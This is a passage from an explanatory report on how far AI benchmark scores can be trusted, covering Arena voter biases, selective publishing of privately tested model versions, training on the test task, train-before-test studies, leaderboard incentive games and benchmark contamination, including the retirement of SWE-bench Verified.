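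The order of the replies affects people too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and found that voters favored the reply on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now corrects for both effects in its rating formula.

AlpacaEval, a popular test with a model judge, shows how much length can matter to such a judge. One GPT-4 model's win rate against its own normal replies was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. With a correction for length, the two scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

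A model judge that tracks human votes well on existing models may track them poorly on a model trained to score well with that judge. Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, writes that preference tuning brought massive gains on tests with model judges but no proportional gains on Arena, which is harder to game. One 2024 paper on a tuning method reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, though Lambert considers it obvious that small models of that period could not match GPT-4 across a broad set of tests.

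### Llama 4 and the best of many versions

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, above models that many users thought better. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the public one. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and had users vote on the public version. TechCrunch reported that it entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

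The second-place score reflected real users' preferences, but it belonged to a model that nobody could use. The gap between the two versions also suggests how many places a developer could gain by tuning for voters, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later the same month and examined how developers choose among versions before release. Singh and colleagues analyzed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Arena let developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. They saw none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this along with their own private tests.

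Publishing the best of several results biases a score upward even if all the versions are identical. Take a model with a true rating of 1,200, and suppose that luck makes each test come out at either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. A developer who runs one test gets 1,200 on average. A developer who tests two copies and publishes the better result reports 1,190 only if both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is

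¼ × 1,190 + ¾ × 1,210 = 1,205

With ten copies, it is almost exactly 1,210. The best of N results is never lower than the first and is sometimes higher, so on average it is higher than a single result whenever the results vary. If the results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain is about 0.56σ for two tests, 1.54σ for ten, 1.87σ for 20 and 2.25σ for 50.

The size of the gain in practice depends entirely on σ, and this is where Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions scattered around an average rating of 1,200. In their summary of findings, the gain is about 100 points from ten versions, but in their account of the simulation, it is about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since more versions should bring a larger gain. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require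 a σ of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 would require about 27. Luck alone produces a σ of only about 11 points after 1,000 votes, so most of the spread in either case would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is reasonably close to the roughly 14 points given by a standard error of 6 points and a factor of 2.25. But that estimate includes only the gain from luck. A developer who tries 27 versions also learns which one voters like best, and keeps that advantage however many votes come in later. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. A reader comparing two companies may disagree if one had 27 attempts and the other had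 one.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real platform. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit the noise by publishing only the higher score. With margins like these, choosing the better of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release. Choosing between different versions is closer to what developers do in practice, but one pair is too few to establish a typical gain.

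Private testing also gives developers users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests graded by a model, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena correctly pointed out that ArenaHard has no human votes and that the result can't be read as a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment is better evidence that Arena-style data helps with Arena-style requests than of how many rating points it adds.

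### How Arena works now

Arena has changed some of its rules since then. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a rating on the day of release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule fairly directly addresses what happened with Llama 4. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

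Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as preliminary if voters tested the model anonymously before its release. The mark stays until the public model has collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the luck from the developer's choice of model because they are independent of the results the developer chose from. If Arena keeps the old votes in the total, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share, so half of it remains when half the votes are old.

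Developers may still test several versions of a model in private and withdraw any of them, and Arena gives them conversation data from the tests. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time, but Arena did neither. A reader who sees a high rating in late 2026 still can't tell how many versions the developer tried.

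The research project has become a large business. LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding in May 2025 and promised to stay neutral. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million. A Chinese news report, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), says the customers for these evaluations include AI developers, so Arena sells analysis to companies that it also ranks.

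Arena no longer bases its scores only on users' votes, of which it says it has more than 82 million. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes a system introduced in July 2026 that ranks models using reward models, which are trained on those votes to predict what users would prefer. A leaderboard for agents, launched in June, also counts behavior such as whether users download the files an agent made or have to correct it. According to the changelog, Arena has repeatedly changed how it calculates these signals, sometimes shifting many models' positions. Two "Arena scores" from 2026 may therefore have little in common.

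### Why preference is worth measuring

Some of what fixed tests miss is useful to readers. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to information, and gives the example of books that become bestsellers by retelling what is already known. A clear explanation of a contract is more useful to most people than a muddled one with the same facts. Voters don't always prefer longer replies. Lambert attributes the high Arena ratings of the Llama 3 chat models to replies that were shorter and cleverer than those of their rivals. Starling Beta rose ten places after preference tuning made its replies longer, and Lambert thinks the extra length helped the people who were rating them.

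A tester also couldn't easily replace votes with a checklist. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgments of texts such as short stories, research papers and computer code. They trained one model to predict the judgments from the texts, then tested how much of its success they could match with computer programs and written criteria. These missed some shared preference in every field, even in mathematics, where the remainder was between 8% and 26% depending on the task. The remainder was largest for fiction and peer review, and larger for community votes than for the choices of editors or prize juries. They didn't study chatbot replies, and they don't claim to know what the remainder consists of. But if chatbot votes are anything like the other community votes, people agree about good replies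 in ways that nobody has yet written into a grading rule.

Developers sometimes have to choose between the two kinds of quality. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that preference tuning had improved its models' results in human comparisons but lowered their scores on fixed benchmarks. More recently, according to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 passed over the final candidates that model judges rated highest in chat and released one that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

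## Does a higher score show a more capable model or a better-prepared one?

The developers of Olmo 3 chose their final version partly by its benchmark scores, so the benchmarks helped to shape the model they would later measure. Other developers let benchmarks influence training earlier. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed examples of requests and replies into the text for the first stage of training, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 by trying alternatives and comparing their benchmark results.

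In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. This differs from contamination, where the benchmark's own questions or answers get into the training data. Developers can train on the test task without breaking any rule, for example by training a model on thousands of school math problems that aren't in GSM8K before testing it on that benchmark.

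A model can have had a lot of this practice without any leak. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks written by experts, followed by a search for overlap between the training text and the benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Pro V2, which tests software repair, no test item shared a run of 13 words with the training text. The search caught all 28 passages that the researchers had planted to check it. A clean result rules out copied text, but it does not measure how much the model had practiced that type of task.

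One way to check whether a model has practised heavily on a benchmark is to alter the tasks slightly. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the grading to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, not just less familiar. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

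### Older and newer models with the same compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K to find out how much of the apparent progress in language models came from preparation. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to describe such preparation in late 2023. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

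Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so a plain comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores instead:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its first stage of training. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
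- c is the point, on the same logarithmic scale, below which models only guess.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.

Suppose that models score 25% on MMLU, the result expected from random guessing, until training compute reaches 10²² operations, and gain 15 points for every tenfold increase after that. An older model trained with 10²³ operations would score 25 + 15 = 40%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model trained with the same compute would score 47%.

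The estimates of θ were just over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. These appear to be large gains in how well developers turn computing power into ability.

Then the researchers gave every model the same preparation. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 math problems with solutions. Older models, many of which had scored no better than guessing, improved far more than newer ones, and the gap between the two groups disappeared. On MMLU, the gap, θ, went from about 7 points to −0.5.

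The tuning settings might have happened to suit older models better. To check, the researchers tried five learning rates (how much each training step changes the model) on the newer models alone and kept each model's best result. This moved θ only from −0.5 to +0.5. They also divided the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese data led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal tuning removed that lead too.

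The finding is firmer for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related analysis, the researchers estimated how much of newer models' advantage was unrelated to preparation. The estimates were −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. A 95% margin is about two standard errors, so newer models could be truly better or worse at school math by up to about 6 points.

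### Recreating the gap on purpose

To test whether preparation caused the gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. Tuning both groups further removed the difference. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's compute and GSM8K score whether it was old or new. The classifier was right 73.9% of the time before the older models were fine-tuned on the practice data and 52.5% of the time afterward, which is little better than chance.

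The researchers also recreated the gap without training anything, by changing the question format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, or on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag with the full-text scoring both tests normally use. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models had an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. Under full-text scoring, their lead on MMLU was small and not significant.

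The questions require the same knowledge in both formats, so newer models had improved mostly at answering by letter. This fits what Gu and colleagues saw in OLMo-1.7-7B, which learned a good deal before it could answer by letter at all. Leaked questions are a weaker explanation, because a model that had memorized the answers should have had some advantage in both formats.

Equal tuning did less to remove newer models' lead on harder tests. The lead vanished on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and on a reasoning test called MuSR. But it shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and stayed significant on both. The practice data may partly explain this, because most of its questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead left after tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6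 and was no longer significant. Some of the lead that remains after equal tuning may still reflect real improvement in the newer models.

Equal preparation also changed which models looked best. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in a ranking of 56, and one moved 21. Qwen 1.5 had seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given amount of compute, but after tuning, the three families scored about the same for the same compute. The best score available for a given amount of compute had appeared to rise since November 2023, but equal preparation shrank that gain to about a sixth of its size. Newer models can still be better in ways this measure leaves out. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to train, but it is far cheaper to run.

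### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some researchers have reported that language models acquire certain abilities suddenly as they grow. Small and medium-sized models score no better than chance on a benchmark, but beyond that size scores rise steeply. Researchers call this pattern emergence, and it worries people trying to predict what the next model will be able to do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models begin to beat chance on MMLU at a smaller size when they have been prepared for the test. Before tuning, the older models began to do so at about 10²² operations of training compute, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used for Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. Tuning also made scores much easier to predict from compute. A straight line relating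 accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before tuning and 95% afterwards.

An earlier explanation attributed sudden jumps to the scoring. Under accuracy, a model gets no credit for a rising probability on the right answer until that probability is the highest, so steady progress can look like a jump. The Brier score and similar measures were proposed as a fix because they depend on the probabilities themselves. But on MMLU the jump remained even with the Brier score, while full-text scoring gave smoother results. This suggests that much of the jump on MMLU marks the size at which an unpracticed model learns to connect an answer with its letter.

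A score near chance is therefore poor evidence that a small model lacks an ability. A modest amount of tuning could bring the ability out, and anyone who can download an open model can do the tuning. The evidence comes mainly from MMLU and GSM8K, so it doesn't rule out that some abilities appear suddenly.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. The equivalent for language models is train-before-test, in which the tester gives every model the same task-specific training before the test. The usual practice of testing models as released is called direct evaluation.

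In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 tuned models. They then compared the resulting rankings with those from direct evaluation. If benchmarks measure something that extends beyond their own questions, different benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order.

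The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one reverses the other. If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

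The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after equal tuning, with τ rising for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 440 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.76 means that they do so for about 220.

Under direct evaluation, even benchmarks of the same skill ranked models differently. GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics, had a τ of 0.55, so someone choosing a model for mathematics could easily have picked a different one depending on which benchmark they used. After tuning, τ was 0.84.

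The researchers then asked how many separate abilities the scores reflected. They used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that accounts for the most variation in a table of scores, then the scale that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first scale explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal tuning. Among the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining compute ranked higher on this scale.

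The 86% comes from a set of models in which the largest had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. With a range that wide, size would separate most pairs of models on almost any test. The result doesn't show whether one number would be enough to rank five leading models of similar size, a question that also matters for indices that combine many benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues also considered whether tuning had created the agreement instead of revealing it. They measured how well each model, before tuning, predicted Wikipedia articles, forum posts and research papers written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking on this measure closely matched the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The shared ranking must therefore have existed before tuning. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning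 makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores.

### Preparing a model without a training set

Train-before-test needs training examples, and many newer benchmarks supply only test questions. Testers who gather their own examples can get very different results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

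Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, has two stages:

1. The tester picks one question with a known answer. The model writes 32 replies, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model does this over and over with the same question, and learns what kind of answer the benchmark expects.
2. The model then works through the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It again writes 32 replies to each, and the software treats the most common final answer as the right one and rewards the replies that gave it.

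If 18 of the model's 32 replies to a problem give 72 as the final answer and the other 14 vary, training rewards the 18, whether or not 72 is correct. Majority voting adds no outside knowledge, so it can only make the model more consistent. That helps as long as the model's most common answer is usually right.

Without the single worked question, the method can fail badly. When Wang and Heckel left out that stage on a test of medical diagnosis, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies. Nearly every reply earned the reward because it agreed with the majority, but accuracy was 25.0%.

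Wang and Heckel checked whether training on the test questions, without the answers, gave models an unfair advantage. They trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. For a small Qwen model, a direct GSM8K test took 19 minutes, the two-stage method took about two hours including the test, and ordinary fine-tuning on a large set of math problems took more than ten hours.

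Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting point for research on reasoning, and to several models that other teams had built from it. In the published results, these models scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After equal preparation, the gap nearly closed, and the original outscored several of them. They conclude that many of the reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

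DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can add reasoning ability beyond knowing the format. Their method trains a model only on its own answers, so it is unlikely to have added that ability.

The 27-point figure has a weakness, though. The "before" scores come from other teams' papers, and the "after" scores come from Wang and Heckel's own setup, which limited the length of replies. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500 illustrate the problem:

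| | Published score | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version tuned for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Gap | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

The tuned version lost almost 4 points after additional training, and the different setup is a likely cause. The starting model's gain of 40 points is far too large for the setup to explain. It could already solve many of these problems, although its score of 0.6% didn't show this.

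Direct evaluation can underrate models on specialized work too. On the diagnosis test, the medical model MedGemma-3-4B-it rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen3 models became about as accurate as human doctors. But each prompt contained all the information about the case. Wang and Heckel didn't try the harder version, in which the model must choose which examinations and laboratory tests to request.

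### Why developers keep preparing

A developer who doesn't prepare a model for a popular benchmark risks losing places to one who does. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this as a mathematical game. The organizer of a benchmark announces how much tuning it will give every model, an amount Δ that is zero under direct evaluation. Each developer then decides how much extra preparation e to add. A model of underlying capability q gets the score v(q, Δ + e), and its developer's payoff is

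payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the extra preparation

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. The competition can settle down if an equilibrium exists, but otherwise some developer always has a reason to change its choice.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Developers know how capable every model is, but the organizer doesn't. With equal preparation, a more capable model scores higher. Preparation never lowers a score, but it brings diminishing gains until the score levels off, while its cost grows at least in proportion to the amount. The extra preparation that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

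Under these assumptions, if the competition settles, it ranks the models by capability, and nobody does any extra preparation. Start with the developer in last place. Preparation that doesn't lift its model above another is wasted money, so it stops. The developer just above then has nobody to hold off and stops too, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. This outcome lasts only if, for every model below first place,

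cost of overtaking the next model up ≥ reward for the higher rank − reward for the present rank

If overtaking takes less spending than that for even one model, there is no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth 10 units more than second, and the developer of the weaker of two models can take it by spending 2 on preparation. It does so, and the stronger model's developer spends a little to retake the lead. Both can keep increasing their spending until the weaker model's developer would have to spend more than 10 to lead, and so spends nothing. The stronger model's developer then drops its own preparation because it is no longer needed, which lets the weaker model's developer take first place for 2 again.

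Chen and colleagues say this describes current benchmarks, but their theorem applies only where the benefit of a higher rank outweighs the effort of reaching it. That seems likely wherever scores are close together, as on old benchmarks that most models have mastered and new ones that hardly any can do.

Equal tuning helps because it uses up the easy gains. A little tuning can add several points to an untuned model's score, but a heavily tuned model needs much more to gain a fraction of a point. Chen and colleagues tuned five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. With no tuning by the organizer, 18 training steps were enough to change the ranking. After the organizer had given every model 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken another 384,668. That number comes from extending curves fitted to runs of only 3,000 steps, so it shouldn't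 be taken literally, but the increase is clearly enormous.

If the organizer raises Δ far enough, overtaking another model takes more effort than it is worth. The only equilibrium is then for nobody to prepare, so the ranking follows capability. *Leaderboard Incentives* therefore treats benchmark design as incentive design. But the game leaves out random variation in scores and developers' uncertainty about each other, both of which real leaderboards have. It also assumes that preparing for a benchmark never makes a model more capable.

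### When preparation is also learning

That last assumption is questionable, and so is the word "familiarity" in the tuning experiments. According to Wang and Heckel, the practice set for MMLU consists largely of reading-comprehension questions. These could hardly teach a model law or chemistry, so older models that caught up on MMLU must have been learning mainly how to answer. The GSM8K practice set, by contrast, contained 600,000 math problems with solutions, about 200 million tokens. An older model that catches up after training on those may well have learned some mathematics. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead was partly a real difference in skill, though one that other developers could easily remove.

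Training for one benchmark can also improve results on others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The trained model also solved tasks it had failed before. Before the training, the model had often built most of a feature but dropped a requirement or tested its work too narrowly. Most of its failed runs on DeepSWE came close to succeeding, and the median one passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Learning to keep track of requirements is useful well beyond a benchmark, even if the model already had most of the skill.

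Testers must also choose how much tuning counts as equal preparation. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned different base models on the same data and tracked their scores during training. A model that started lower could learn faster and overtake one that started higher, so the ranking can depend on how long the models are tuned. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want models tuned until the benefits level off, which can take a lot of compute.

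Most people never tune a model. If a company plans to use the Llama model in the table as it comes, the gap between 0.6% and 50.0% is the one that matters, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct evaluation is the right guide to a model's performance as released. Train-before-test measures its potential performance after adaptation, which is more useful to someone choosing a base model to build on, or to a researcher testing whether a model learned anything from a new training method.

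The evidence on potential also doesn't cover today's leading models. Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and nearly all their benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, with no long tasks involving tools. Each benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples. They also left out six benchmarks because tuning behaved oddly on them, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Leaving these out may have made the remaining benchmarks agree better than benchmarks in general would. Wang and Heckel's voting method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look quite different, so agreement between replies is a poor sign of correctness.

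Outsiders often can't run train-before-test on closed models, because some companies don't easily allow customers to tune them. Zhang and colleagues consider this the companies' fault and hope the method will give them a reason to change. Until they do, a reader comparing two closed models has to rely on direct evaluation, usually with little information about how much either model was prepared for the benchmark.

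## How much of a score is memory of the test?

A model can also score well because the test's questions or answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes. Developers gather training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Test writers often build questions from public material that may already be in a model's training data. And anyone who tests a closed model sends the questions to its developer, who may store them and train on them.

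How much a leak helps depends on what leaked. Suppose the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips were a test question:

| What leaked | Example | What a model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | The text about 48 clips in April and half as many in May | Familiarity with the wording |
| The question and answer | The same text, with "72" | The answer |
| A paraphrase | A solved problem about selling 48 stamps one week and half as many the next | The method, and here the answer too |
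| A discussion of the solution | A forum post advising readers to halve 48 and then add | The step that people find hard |

Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) includes paraphrases but generally not questions without answers. Wang and Heckel's MATH500 experiment supports that exclusion, because seeing the questions alone gave almost no advantage.

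### Looking for leaks

Searching for overlapping text is a good way to find copies. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team found benchmark questions in several popular open training sets, including MATH problems in NuminaMath.

The filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data are bad at finding paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. When they ran the filters on these matches, no single filter removed more than 6.5%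 of them.

Not all of this is clearly contamination, though. One of the MBPP matches is a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might include. In a clearer case, the same search found at least 49.5% of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, despite the developers' own filtering. They have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because Olmo's data is public, so the finding doesn't suggest that closed models are cleaner. Of 30 developers that Zhang, Klyman and colleagues surveyed in 2024, nine had released their training data or published usable figures on overlap.

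Marker strings, also called canary strings, are unique pieces of text that a benchmark's authors put in its files. Developers can filter any document that contains one out of their training data, and a model that can produce the string has probably seen the files. But people copy questions without the string, and the original sources of any borrowed material never had it. A model may also have learned the string from a page that only mentions it.

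People without access to a model's training data can test for memorization by asking the model to complete benchmark problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the rest. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

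Some endings can be guessed without having seen the problem, so this test needs a baseline. The 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, was held after both models were released. Given the first 80% of each of its 30 problems, Qwen completed five exactly and Llama completed three. A model may also have learned a question without being able to recite it, and a developer can train a model not to reveal its training data. So a model's failure to recite test questions is weak evidence that they weren't in its training data.

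Testers can also rewrite the questions with new wording or new numbers, much as MaxxBench alters software tasks. If the new questions are no harder, a large drop in the score suggests that the model was relying on memory. A steady score doesn't rule out memory, because the model may remember a method or key fact that still applies after the rewrite.

The remaining approach is to test a model on questions written after its training ended. In a famous early case, GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older Codeforces problems and none of the newer ones. New questions can't have leaked word for word, but they may be harder than the old ones, and an easy one may be an old question reworded. They also stop being new once developers train the next models.

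### The end of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether a model could repair real software. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had created this version of SWE-bench, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on it. It gave two reasons, defective tests and contamination, which were connected.

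Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that a programmer later fixed. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes before and after the programmer's fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

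Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, could reject a correct solution. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers for each task, and kept 500 for the Verified version in 2024. By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks.

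It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found material defects in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the problem didn't require. One task asks for a tool to read Python type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a working solution with any other function name fails.
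- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. The original fix for one task in a mathematics library dealt with three separate problems. The model sees a report of only one, but the tests check all three.
- The other 5.1% had various defects.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. A model that failed these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Near that level, a model can't gain much more by getting better at programming, because it would have to pass tasks that a good programmer would usually fail.

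### Why memory helps most on vague tasks

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and the release notes describe it. The release notes are an example of the fourth kind of leak in the table, a discussion of the solution.

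On a task with a narrow test, the chance of passing is roughly

P(pass) = P(the model can fix the problem) × P(the fix has the form the tests demand)

A hypothetical model can fix the problem 90% of the time. If the report doesn't name a parameter and the tests accept only one of ten equally sensible names, the model passes 9% of the time without memory and 90% of the time if it remembers the name. If the report gives the name, the model passes 90% of the time either way. Remembering the whole solution to a clear task might still help a weak model, but a strong one needs this less. As models improve, memory therefore matters most on the defective tasks, and nearly all the points the leading models had left to gain were on those tasks.

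OpenAI tested how common such memories were by having GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, original fix and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One model judged how much the answers revealed, and for the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away.

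All three companies' models had been trained on at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one task description, reproduced the exact condition that the original programmer had added, along with its class and method. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for another fix and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, produced details of the task description and the corrected line of code.

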